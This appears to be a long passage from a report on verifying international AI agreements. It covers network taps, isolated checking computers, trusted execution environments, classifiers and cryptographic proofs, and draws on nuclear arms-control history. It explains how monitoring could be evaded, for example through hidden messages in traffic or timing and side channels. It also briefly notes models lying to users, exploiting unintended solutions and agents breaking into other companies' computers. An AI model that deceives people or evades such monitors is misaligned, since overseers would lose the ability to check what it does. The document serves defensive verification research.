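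Neutron measurements are also slow to repeat. A computer can quickly repeat a cryptographic protocol until almost no doubt remains, but a neutron measurement can take from tens of minutes to hours, so Marleau and colleagues think more than a few tens per object would be impractical. With so few measurements, a single false alarm could cause a political dispute.

A failed measurement may also expose the secret. In the one-detector example, if the neutron source never switched on, the detector would show only its preload of 620. The inspector could subtract this from 1,000 and learn that the warhead lets 380 neutrons through. Repeating the subtraction for every detector would reveal the whole image.

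Smaller errors could leak the image slowly. If the source always delivered 1% too few neutrons, the warhead would let through about 376 instead of 380, and the total would be about 996. Nobody could notice this in one reading, but the shortfall is always 1% of the number the host wants to hide. After roughly 280 measurements, an inspector who had kept the results could detect the shortfall in the average, and comparing the averages from different detectors would reveal an image. Placing the warhead slightly off-centre every time would have a similar effect.

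Marleau and colleagues suggest shuffling the readings so the inspector sees all the counts but not where each detector stood. One abnormal count would still show a mismatch. They caution that the spread of the counts might reveal something even without the positions. The host could instead review the results first and withhold any that would reveal secrets, but then the inspector would lose much of the benefit of choosing the preloads.

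Inspectors would also want to see the equipment reject a fake, since a device that accepts everything is useless. With this design, that demonstration would expose part of the preload.

Some criticisms concern politics rather than physics. In a cryptographic zero-knowledge proof, the verifier cannot use the record of the exchange to convince anyone else, because it could have invented that record. But in arms control, both governments may want to convince allies or the public that the check was genuine. Marleau and colleagues add that a host might deliberately fail some tests, as a threat or to keep others guessing.

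Sandia researchers later developed CONFIDANTE, a system that needs no preload. It compares two objects at the same time, on opposite sides of a neutron detector. A cylinder turns around the detector, and each half of it has openings where the other half blocks neutrons.

For example, each object might send 60 neutrons a second from its left part and 40 from its right. When the cylinder admits neutrons from the left of one object, it admits them from the right of the other, so the detector counts 60 + 40 = 100. After half a turn it counts 40 + 60, which is also 100. If the second object instead sent 50 from each part, the count would change from 110 to 90 as the cylinder turned.

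A flat count means the objects match, and the detector never contains a preload that an equipment failure could expose. A mismatch still reveals something about how the objects differ, and the inspector needs a genuine reference.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

Two states could apply several of these ideas to AI. A power meter at a data centre could report a monthly total rather than a reading every second. The total could still point to a hidden run, but it would not show when each declared run started and stopped. As with the Open Skies sensors, the states would need to set a minimum as well as a maximum quality for the meter, so that the host could not install a useless one. They could calibrate it on a known load, much as the treaty's members test cameras on painted bars.

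The inspector's random choice would also work in AI verification. Baker and colleagues already propose that the prover take apart a random sample of monitoring devices. If the prover supplied the devices, the inspector could choose the sample instead.

Chips are the closest equivalent to weapons, because they are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal. But unlike a warhead, a chip can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, so confirming that it is where its owner declared it to be does not show what it is computing.

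A computation has no agreed physical signature. The mass and materials of a warhead largely determine how many neutrons pass through it, and a chemical's structure determines its fingerprint. But an operator can change the power use of a training run by slowing it down, moving part of it elsewhere or adding unnecessary calculations, and still end up with much the same model. An AI version of the OPCW's database would need signatures that still identify forbidden work after the operator has disguised it.

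Software is in one respect much easier to compare than warheads. If both sides have a cryptographic fingerprint of an approved program, they can check whether another copy is identical. The check needs no neutron source and has no random errors. The fingerprint can serve as the reference indefinitely, so no reference object has to be kept under guard.

But the comparison is too strict to catch someone who wants to avoid a match. Changing one of a model's billions of weights gives it a different fingerprint, even though the model may behave as before. A looser test would have to measure how similar two models are, and the states would need to agree on how much similarity counts as a match. A warhead's owner cannot as easily make a fake pass a well-designed template test, because replacing plutonium with another material changes what the detectors record.

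Copying causes an even greater difficulty. Plutonium that inspectors have watched a state remove from a warhead cannot still be in another one, but a state that deletes a model in front of inspectors may have an identical copy on a drive in another building. A check could prove that the deleted file was the right one without showing how many copies remain.

Bubble detectors also offer AI verifiers little help with the double problem of trust. They avoid hardware Trojans because they record neutrons without electronics. An ordinary electricity meter might be almost as simple, but a device that checks which program ran, or how many operations it performed, has to process digital data. It would therefore be a computer too, and both sides would have to trust its chips and code.

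## AI verification systems built to release only an agreed answer

Two rivals are unlikely to find a computer that both trust completely. Designers of AI verification systems therefore try to divide the work so that each side relies on its own equipment and the verifier receives only an answer in a format agreed beforehand.

### Which checks need secret data

The framework that Baker and colleagues propose starts with declarations, in which a state reports how it uses its AI chips. The verifier then has to establish four things:

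1. The declarations are accurate. For example, a declared model really did come from the declared code and data.
2. The declared uses follow the rules. A model might have to stay below an agreed score on a test of how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction.
3. The known data centres did no significant work that the state left out of its declarations.
4. The state has no hidden data centres.

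Checking accuracy and compliance requires the prover's most sensitive data, such as its code, training data and weights. Searching for hidden data centres requires none of these, although the chip inventories and intelligence work involved expose other secrets.

A verifier could account for the computing in known data centres by adding up the chip time that each declared job needed, but it would have to know something about every job. Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to rule out large training runs without seeing any code. Operators would divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. A slow connection can carry the text that a model reads and writes, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange when many groups train a model together. Inspectors would need to check only the connections, so they would learn nothing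 about the model, but they also couldn't tell what anyone was using it for.

Checking rules about how people use a model takes more evidence. Cankaya argues that totals, such as the computation in a training run, reveal too little to stop a state from secretly developing or using AI. He wants evidence detailed enough to identify every calculation a model performs. A system that collects this much detail must strictly limit what it releases.

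### Following one request through a data centre

Cankaya published his design in June 2026 as a working draft and asked readers to find its faults. Nobody has built the whole system.

Suppose a customer asks a model to summarise a contract. The model runs on a group of servers whose only permitted link to the outside is a monitored optical fibre. Guards, sensors and inspections are supposed to rule out any other link. The system records the request as follows:

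1. The request arrives over the fibre, and the summary leaves the same way. A network tap receives a copy of both, mixed with everything else the servers send and receive.
2. The tap divides this traffic into blocks without knowing what they contain, and computes a hash of each block. It sends only the hashes to the verifier. It does not add timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message. Each side notes the time when the hashes arrive.
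3. A splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the tap sends. The prover computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else.
4. The prover's relay turns the light signal into an electrical one and back again, and sends it on at times the prover chooses. This removes messages hidden in the timing or the properties of the light. Another splitter lets the verifier's equipment check that the relay did not change the hashes.
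5. The prover stores the traffic, together with a private list of what each block contains.

The splitters are simple enough for both sides to inspect. One common type is made of glass fibres fused together so that light divides between them. It has no electronics that could hide a malicious circuit.

Some weeks later, the verifier picks hashes at random, and one of them covers the contract request. The verifier sends its choice over a one-way link to a small group of isolated computers inside the prover's data centre. The prover trusts one of these computers, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. They have different suppliers, hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all.

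1. The prover gives each computer the stored traffic for the chosen hashes and the settings the model used.
2. Each computer hashes the traffic again and compares the result with the original hash. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match, the prover has failed the check.
3. Each computer runs the declared model on the contract request to see whether it produces the same summary. A different summary leads to an investigation, because the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault.
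4. Each computer runs the agreed screening program, which might check whether the model is on an approved list and whether the request served a forbidden purpose.
5. The computers compare their verdicts. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.
6. If they agree, the result goes to both sides at once. When there is no problem, it may contain only the hashes that the verifier chose, which the verifier already had. Otherwise it can point to the hash of the suspicious block.

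| Stage | What the prover sees | What the verifier sees | What the verifier's equipment handles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | All traffic and hashes | Hashes and their arrival times | All traffic |
| Choosing samples | The chosen hashes | The chosen hashes | The chosen hashes |
| Repeating the work | The traffic and settings it supplies | Nothing | Sampled traffic, the model and its settings |
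| Releasing the result | The agreed result | The agreed result | The agreed result |

The verifier's equipment therefore handles the prover's secrets, even though the verifier never sees them. Protecting them depends on controlling everything that leaves that equipment. The hashes may also reveal a little information, because the number arriving each hour could show roughly how busy the servers are.

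The isolated computers pose the greatest risk to the prover, because they hold model weights and customer data and can run complex programs. Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits from them could matter. But they might fill only three server racks, so they would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

A computer simple enough to trust is usually too slow to run a large AI model. Each side in the design therefore uses a small trusted computer to supervise a powerful one that it doesn't have to trust. The small computer passes on the contract request but withholds the summary that the prover says the model produced. The powerful computer can't copy an answer it hasn't seen, so it has to run the model to pass the check.

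The repeated calculation must also match the original exactly, but rounding differences between machines can change a model's answer. The prover therefore records the chip type, exact weights, software versions, how it divided the work among chips and how many requests the model handled together. These details stay on the isolated computers.

### Why a small sample can be enough

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

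1 − (1 − p)^n

If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. This holds whether the data centre produced a million records or a trillion, so a larger data centre need not require more checking.

Random sampling easily misses rare violations, as it does in the search for leaking prompts. The method therefore suits rules against large-scale activity better than rules meant to prevent single requests that could do serious harm.

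Cankaya also relies on the fact that a state cheating on an agreement usually wants to stay in it. Unlike someone attacking a computer system, who can often keep trying after many failures, a state caught cheating once may lose the agreement, so even a moderate chance of discovery may deter cheating.

The network tap can't detect work whose results stay inside the servers. An optional check would fill the servers' memory with random data and then request the contents of randomly chosen positions. A server hiding a program in memory would have no room for all the random data, and fetching the missing part from another machine should take measurably longer. The check reveals nothing about the prover's work, because the random data overwrites it. But normal work has to stop for tens of minutes while the working memory fills, or for hours if the check includes the disks.

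### Tests of the network tap

Cankaya and colleagues describe the tap in more detail in their paper on fingerprinting traffic. They have not tested any hardware, and the only test they mention is a software simulation that processed about 39 megabits per second. They say the design still needs empirical validation.

A real data centre with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, would generate about 40 gigabytes of traffic per second if every token travelled in its own 200-byte package. That is more than 8,000 times what the simulation handled.

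Specialised hardware could probably close this gap. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published figures that 12 hashing circuits could handle about 410,000 megabits per second, more than the data centre would need. The circuits would take up roughly an eighth of a programmable chip that costs about $4,000. But the calculation covers only one component, so it does not show that the complete device would work or withstand an attack by a state.

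The storage estimates are also deliberately pessimistic. In a year, the prover would store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic and the verifier about 200 petabytes of hashes. The prover's disks would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Putting several tokens in each package and hashing larger blocks could reduce the storage many times over.

Larger blocks would also make it harder for the verifier to guess what a hash covers. A language model typically chooses from about 200,000 tokens, so if each hash covered a single token in a predictable package, the verifier could try them all. Even a passage of several tokens may be guessable, because ordinary language is predictable. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful passage shorter than seven tokens within a month. They recommend at least ten tokens per package,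 or hashing 100 packages together.

The tap also has to prevent either side from hiding messages in the traffic. Network packets contain some numbers that the sender can choose freely, and these could serve as a code. The tap would overwrite them with random numbers, but whoever supplied those numbers could hide a message in them instead, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the tap combines them digit by digit, writing 1 where the digits differ and 0 where they match. For example, 0110 and 1010 give 1100. As long as one side chose its number at random, the other cannot control the result.

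The largest remaining gap is that small variations in the model's answers could carry hidden information out of the data centre. The isolated computers can detect such variations if they can repeat every calculation exactly. Progress has been quick. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek released software that makes calculations exactly repeatable for one of its leading models, apparently with little loss of speed.

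### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that other software on the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or change. AI chips with this feature are already on sale. Both sides could agree on a program, run it inside the environment on the prover's data, and receive only the program's output.

Hardware attestation confirms that the right program is running. The verifier sends the chip a new random number, which the chip includes in its signed certificate so that the prover can't reuse an old certificate.

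Harack reports that the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of exchange. They showed how several organisations could inspect the same code and then run it on private data from more than one of them, without revealing their data to each other. He believes AI companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale today. However, the organisations in the demonstration were cooperating and had far less reason to attack each other's systems than rival states would.

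Harack also points out that the verifier may have secrets to protect. A test of whether a model could help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge. If the prover knew the questions in advance, it could also train the model to pass that particular test. Running the test in a protected environment could hide the questions from the prover and the model from the verifier.

The prover can't be sure what a test with secret questions measures. The verifier could replace biology questions with questions about chip design and learn how good the model is at designing chips. The two sides might need a third party to confirm that the questions match the claim.

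Even a program with a valid certificate can include secrets in its output. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, study language models that answer questions about private documents. In one example, someone asks whether a patient's symptoms are consistent with a heart condition. A model could answer yes and then give the patient's age and smoking habits as reasons.

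Duddu and He trained models to avoid revealing sensitive details word for word. A separate program checked each answer and rephrased any that still revealed something sensitive. They report negligible leakage, little extra computation, and a drop of less than six percentage points in performance on other tasks. But the owner of the data has to define what is sensitive, which a developer can't do for a property it hasn't discovered. A program that can answer only "yes" or "no" is safer in this respect because its answers have no room for details.

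Users of these environments also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China would have to trust an American company such as Nvidia or Intel not to help the US government. Duddu and He leave side-channel attacks out of their study. Scher and Thiergart, like Harack, doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

To reduce this dependence, Harack proposes a secure neutral data centre that both sides would oversee. The prover's own hardware would make commitments as it worked, and the prover would later bring the matching data to the centre for checking. This resembles Cankaya's design, except that the secret data would leave the prover's premises. Cankaya prefers not to let the data leave, even encrypted, although that means guarding a separate group of isolated computers at every site.

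### Classifiers with a fixed set of answers

Both sides could approve a classifier, a program that sorts its input into categories, and allow it to report only "permitted" or "not permitted". It would still need a secure place to run, such as a trusted execution environment or Cankaya's isolated computers. The two sides would have to trust both the classifier's results and the machine running it.

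A program can check whether a model is on an approved list by comparing hashes. Deciding whether a conversation is helping someone commit fraud takes much more judgement, and simple keyword searches are easy to get around. Cankaya describes a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer carries at most two bits.

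He also describes a prototype inspector by Hausenloy and Li, built on Anthropic's model Claude. It reads measurements such as a chip's power use, memory use and temperature, and judges whether the chip is training a model or running one. It also reports its confidence and the measurements that led to its verdict. These details help an investigator but would give a rival more information than the verdict alone.

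How the classifier reports its results also affects how much it reveals. Separate verdicts on 3,000 samples could carry up to 3,000 bits, while one combined verdict carries at most one. But a combined verdict of "not permitted" doesn't tell the verifier which samples are suspicious. If exactly one is, identifying it takes about 11.6 more bits (log2 3,000).

Combining the verdicts makes the classifier's mistakes more serious. If it wrongly flags one in every 1,000 permitted requests, a sample of 3,000 would produce three false alarms on average, and about 95% of checks on a fully compliant state would end in "not permitted". The two sides could use a more accurate classifier or allow a set number of alarms, but allowing alarms would also let some violations through.

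Anthropic already uses a related system, Clio, to analyse how customers use Claude. Clio gives staff only high-level summaries, and Cankaya notes that Anthropic deliberately does not connect it to automatic enforcement. A treaty would rely more on a classifier's output, and the prover would have a strong reason to look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

The two sides would also have to decide whether anyone could change the classifier later. Cankaya wants to be able to check old records with new programs, but allowing new programs makes it harder to settle in advance what the system can reveal.

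### Cryptographic proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof could show that an answer came from the trained model the prover had committed to, without revealing the model's weights. The verifier would not need to place any equipment near the prover's data, and neither side would have to trust a chip manufacturer. The main drawback is the amount of computation needed to make the proofs.

The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that a newer system, FlashProve, takes around 71 to 93 times as long to make a proof as a fast conventional system takes to process the prompt.

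A system built by Song, an independent researcher, took 450 seconds to make a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. An ordinary processor can check the proof in about 10 milliseconds. Song measured these times himself and has not yet completed the argument that this version is zero-knowledge. The system also checks only a sample of the calculation, so at its default settings a prover could skip almost half of the work and still pass. Lowering this limit from 50% to 10% would take about 6.6 times as much computation per proof.

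Cankaya shows that slow proofs could still be useful for random checks. He imagines a company with 200,000 AI chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. At zkLLM's speed, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests had broken the rules, though that could still be as many as 4.8 million a day.

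For a model 100 times larger, he estimates the same assurance would take 1,000 chips, or 0.5% of the company's total. This assumes that the computing needed for the proofs keeps growing as slowly as it did in zkLLM's tests on much smaller models. The proofs would show only that the declared model produced each answer. To show that a request served a permitted purpose, the company would also have to prove the classifier's work, which would take more computing.

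Many proof systems leak information in two other ways. They usually require the prover to disclose the model's architecture, such as its number of layers. They also tend to replace the model's rounded decimal numbers with whole numbers, which are easier to handle in a proof. The whole-number version occasionally gives a different answer from the real model, and an honest prover then can't produce a valid proof. Song points out that these failures depend on hidden values inside the model, so a verifier who sees enough failures can learn about the model. His system avoids the substitution by checking the real calculation and allowing for rounding errors.

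Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the time for making a proof from minutes to milliseconds by giving up zero knowledge. The prover commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation. The verifier then checks a random path through the network:

1. It picks one number in the output and asks for the values and weights that produced it.
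2. It repeats that small part of the calculation to see whether the number is right.
3. It picks one of the values that went into the calculation and checks it in the same way.
4. It continues until it reaches the original input.

Starting from the output matters because two models may behave almost identically in their early layers, so a check at one random point could miss the difference. In experiments on an image classifier and a language model with 7 billion parameters, the path check reliably detected models that behaved very differently from the declared one. Anchuri and colleagues tried several ways of forging the intermediate values and none worked, but they have not proved that every forgery would fail.

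Each check reveals some of the model. In a network with 30 layers of 4,000 neurons, where every neuron receives values from all the neurons in the previous layer, checking one path would reveal 120,000 weights, or 0.025% of the total. After 1,000 random paths, the verifier would have about 22% of the weights. This may be acceptable to a company whose customers want to know they are getting the model they paid for, but not to a state protecting its best model from a rival. Anchuri and colleagues suggest that their method could still need much less computation than existing proofs if zero knowledge were added.

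| Method | What it can disclose | What the parties must trust | Measured cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environment | Whatever the program outputs | The chip manufacturer | Low, according to Duddu and He | Chips on sale; demonstrations between cooperating parties |
| Fixed-answer classifier | One of a few agreed answers | The classifier and the machine running it | Depends on the classifier | Prototypes |
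| Zero-knowledge proof | Often the model's architecture | Cryptographic assumptions | 803 seconds for 13 billion parameters (zkLLM); 450 seconds for 0.6 billion (Song) | Research prototypes |
| Lighter proof | Some weights and intermediate values | Cryptography, and that forging a consistent path is hard | Milliseconds | Research prototype |

The two times for zero-knowledge proofs come from different machines and tasks, so they do not show which system is faster.

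### Working parts and unfinished designs

Many parts of Cankaya's design already work in other settings. The German stock exchange uses 60 network devices in Frankfurt to copy and timestamp trading data. Nuclear researchers have built working information barriers. Other researchers have prototyped a small device that rechecks a processor's work before releasing any output. Cankaya has also written software that exactly repeats the calculations of a language model with 4 billion parameters, but it is not yet efficient.

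Nobody has yet built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic using only fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with than programmable ones. Tests of memory checks are at an early stage, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such a check can tell one server's memory from its neighbour's. He also hasn't settled how to install the isolated computers, how to power them without creating a side channel, or where the verifier's end of the system would be.

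Building the checks into AI chips could eventually make some of this equipment unnecessary. For example, a chip could count its own operations and report only the total. Nvidia's H100 chip already has counters for this, but they are meant to help engineers find faults and are not designed to resist tampering. Ansari finds that secure counters and cryptographic proofs of training are among the methods treaties need most, but among the least mature. He cites an estimate that chip-based methods would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

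Cankaya wants a system that states can add to existing data centres within weeks or months of deciding to. Cankaya and colleagues say a first demonstration of the tap could use one server running a model, one tap and one server to check the results. They expect it to represent the technology of a larger system fairly well, since scaling up would mostly mean adding more of the same equipment. But it could not show whether guards and sensors can close every other route into and out of a full-sized data centre.

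## What narrow claims leave unchecked

Limiting what a verifier can learn protects the prover, but it can make cheating easier to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this conflict is the main obstacle to arms control. States could remove the fear of cheating by letting their rivals inspect everything, but they usually refuse because an inspector looking for banned weapons at a base may also learn how best to attack it.

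### When an agreement is possible

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, an agreement is possible only if some level of access meets two requirements. The verifier must be likely enough to detect cheating that the prover does better by complying, and the check must not reveal so much that the verifier would do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting what it has learned.

In simplified form, the first requirement is:

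[s + d × (1 − s)] × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that a secret project succeeds in a given year, and d is the chance that the verifier detects a project that has not yet succeeded. R is what the prover gains from the agreement, G is what it would gain from a successful project, and c is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating and the right side is the expected gain. The theory assumes that nobody can hide a success, so the prover loses R in that case too.

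Suppose a state could secretly train a forbidden model, with a 10% chance of success each year. Success would be worth 120 points to the state, trying would cost 1 point, and the agreement is worth 20. The expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 120 − 1, or 11 points. The expected loss is 2 + 18d, where d is the verifier's chance of detecting the project, so d must be at least 50% to deter cheating.

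Suppose the agreement is worth 10 points to the verifier. If the check gives the verifier information worth more than 10 points in a race or a war, the verifier will be tempted to break the agreement. The table compares four possible checks, using invented figures.

| Check | Chance of detecting a secret project | Value of the leak to the verifier | Can it support an agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
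| Satellites and spies only | 20% | 0 | No, cheating pays |
| Full access to sites, code and records | 90% | 30 | No, it reveals too much |
| Chip counts and total computation at all known sites | 60% | 4 | Yes |
| Total computation of declared runs only | 25% | 1 | No, cheating pays |

Rivals who could not reach an agreement under full access can reach one if the verifier checks only chip counts and totals. If they narrow the check further, to declared runs, an agreement is again impossible because the verifier would probably miss a secret run.

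An agreement can also stop working even if the check stays the same. If better algorithms raised the secret project's chance of success to 15% a year, the verifier would need an 82% chance of detecting it. Only full access would give the verifier that chance, and the prover could not safely allow it.

### How the conflict affected past negotiations

The INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles of intermediate range, shows how narrower inspections can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either.

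The United States later proposed giving inspectors access to only one production site. A sensor there would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of permitted missiles. American officials understood that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations but judged the check good enough.

No such compromise emerged in Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and at sites belonging to a security agency that had hidden the programmes and also protected Saddam. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting against him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and Coe and Vaynman think the failure to settle the question contributed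 to the 2003 war.

States sometimes avoid the problem by limiting only what they can already see. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and which spies could easily count. They reached no similar agreement on armies or aircraft. Britain opposed the inspections such an agreement would have required, partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks were.

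Coe and Vaynman use government records to show that officials worried about this conflict. The records are good evidence that the conflict mattered, but it is harder to show that the failed negotiations would have succeeded without it.

The conflict is worse when permitted and forbidden activities share a site. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies how technology with both civilian and military uses affects cooperation. Daley uses this work to compare missile silos, which are easy to recognise, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. He places AI data centres between the two. Data centres are large and use a lot of power, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

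### Why limits on computation go out of date

Even a perfectly accurate check can miss the danger if the claim is about the wrong thing. States care about what a model can do. A limit on training computation is easier to state and check than a limit on abilities, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took roughly 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. But the proposal acknowledges that better algorithms and data keep making models more capable for the same amount of computation.

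If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a run at the limit of 10^24 would achieve what took 8 × 10^24 when the states signed the agreement. That is more than either of those models used. To keep abilities at the original level, the states would have to lower the limit to about 1.3 × 10^23.

The proposal allows the parties to change the limits later. But to choose a new limit, they would need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and some of the best evidence would be in the laboratories' secret research. A state might have to disclose a discovery to show that the old limit was too high.

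Developers can also improve results without training a new model, by using more computation when the model answers a question. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem in 5% of attempts and a program can recognise a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A check on training would not detect this improvement. Daley therefore defends training computation as a useful warning sign for now, but not as a permanent measure of what AI can do.

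The proposal would also restrict AI research, to limit improvements in algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how states might check compliance with such restrictions. It cites a study of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these techniques with less computing power than eight H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, provide. The proposed agreement would let people keep up to 16 of these chips outside monitored sites, so much of this research could continue undetected.

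Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in larger models, so testing them properly takes more chips and is easier to detect. A limit on computation would still leave some research unchecked. The checks that Scher considers for research include permanent auditors inside AI companies, software that monitors employees, and reviews of all their code. These would catch some of what the limit misses, but they would also expose many of the secrets that the narrow claim was supposed to protect.

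### Dangers nobody put in the claim

Experts can at least foresee that algorithms will improve. A harder problem is a dangerous ability or tendency that nobody thought to mention when the states wrote the agreement.

Developers cannot fully predict what their own systems will do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that current models tend to lie to their users and exploit unintended solutions to tasks, despite their developers' best efforts. Suppose a developer tests AI agents on security tasks, and the agents break into another company's computers. The developer might not find out until the other company reports the attack, and counting training operations would not have revealed the danger.

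Bucknall and colleagues suggest limiting verification to what all parties already know, which keeps a rival from discovering new abilities. The strongest objection to such narrow claims is that verifiers will not discover new dangers either. An open-ended assessment might find them, but it would also show the rival much more.

The states could instead test their own models and let the other side verify only that they had done so. Cankaya gives the example of a rule that lets developers use only approved models, with approval depending on a standard set of tests. The verifier could learn that a model had passed without seeing its answers. But the tests would cover only dangers that somebody had already thought of, so the states would have to keep updating them.

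### Fixed and reprogrammable checks

The need for updates leads to a dispute over whether the parties should be able to change a check after agreeing on it. Cankaya thinks they should, and gives examples of rules that they cannot test by totaling training operations, such as requiring models to reason in text that people can understand, or banning their use for fraud and covert influence campaigns.

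His system would therefore keep detailed records and let the parties examine them later with new programs. Any one program may have weaknesses that a cheater can exploit, but if the records remain available, the cheater also has to worry about programs written later.

The devices that record the evidence would stay fixed. Only the programs that analyse it, on isolated computers inside the prover's data centre, could change.

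The argument against adding new programs is that each one reopens the question of what the verifier may learn. Suppose the parties approve a program that reports whether a model is on an approved list, and three years later the verifier proposes one that reports whether any training run used a certain algorithm. The new program could detect forbidden research, but it would also reveal to a rival whether the prover had discovered that algorithm. The prover would have created its records without knowing that they would be checked for this.

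New programs also let the verifier adapt its questions to earlier answers, which can reveal far more than questions fixed in advance.

Which argument is stronger depends on the rule. A fixed program is probably enough to add up the operations in a training run. But if a state accepts a rule against using AI for fraud and insists on a program that nobody can change, the check will get worse over time, because people will invent new kinds of fraud and new ways of hiding them.

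### Possible compromises

The parties could agree at the start on how to add a claim. Both might have to approve each new program after testing it on invented data to see what it reveals. Daley recommends that these tests include repeated queries and combinations with other data. He also wants any demand for more access to be supported by tested evidence that the existing checks are inadequate.

A veto would protect the prover from intrusive questions, but a cheating prover could use it to block the program most likely to detect the cheating. The parties could instead agree that new programs apply only to records made after a certain date, which would protect older secrets but also leave older violations unchecked by those programs.

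Another compromise is to disclose more only when something looks wrong, as in the step-by-step procedure that Cankaya wants for anomalies. He leaves the steps open, but they might be:

1. The isolated computers repeat the calculation to rule out a random error.
2. The prover gives those computers more detail about the hardware and software it used.
3. Experts whom both sides trust examine the suspicious record inside the data centre.
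4. Inspectors visit the servers that produced it.

If most anomalies turned out to be random errors, the procedure would usually end at the first step and reveal little. To discourage the verifier from causing faults on purpose, Cankaya suggests agreeing on how many faults the system may have before they count as suspicious.

The third step depends on outsiders. Coe and Vaynman point out that a third party could in principle remove the conflict by seeing everything and reporting only whether the prover complied. But the verifier would have to trust the third party to report cheating, and the prover would have to trust it to keep out the verifier's spies. Iraq had good reason to doubt that the inspectors could keep spies out.

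The parties could also limit the number of queries, preferably by capping how many answers leave the computers rather than how many records the computers examine. Records that stay inside reveal nothing to the verifier as long as the computers are secure, and examining fewer of them would weaken the check considerably. By Cankaya's figures, checking 300 records instead of 3,000 would cut the chance of catching a violation that affects 0.1% of records from about 95% to 26%.

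Deletion dates for the records would protect the prover from programs written long afterwards. They are easier to enforce in Cankaya's system than in most others, because the prover keeps the records and the verifier has only their cryptographic fingerprints. The prover can therefore delete the records without trusting the verifier to do so. However, a cheater would then have to avoid discovery only until the deletion date. If records were deleted after two years, a program written three years after a violation would have no records of it to examine.

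### Who decides what is adequate

Even with these compromises, rivals must still decide how much checking is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

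Daley takes this point from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. Scientists can measure how small an explosion an instrument can detect and how often it gives false alarms. Politicians then decide how much of the remaining risk to tolerate, and may exaggerate or play down the uncertainty to suit their aims.

A state could make an underground nuclear test harder to detect by setting off the bomb in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban argued that even the possibility of such cheating was unacceptable. Supporters replied that cheating this way would be difficult and would harm the state if discovered. Scientific evidence alone could not settle how much risk of cheating to accept.

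An AI agreement would face the same kind of argument over how large a hidden training run the verifier must be able to detect, how reliably and how soon. The danger of the technology alone is unlikely to settle this. In *Trust but Quantify*, Miars, Riley and colleagues scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, while START I, a treaty on American and Soviet nuclear weapons, scored 59.

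Miars and colleagues think politics explains these exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. Their scores depend on weights they chose, and the scores measure how extensive the rules are rather than how well they work. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides have to be open to an agreement before they can seriously consider how to enforce it.

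Daley combines Gallagher's argument with Coe and Vaynman's in a feedback loop:

1. A state fears what its rival could infer from compliance data, so it restricts the data.
2. The rival becomes less certain that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand a stricter standard.
4. The stricter standard requires more access, which makes the first state more afraid of spying.

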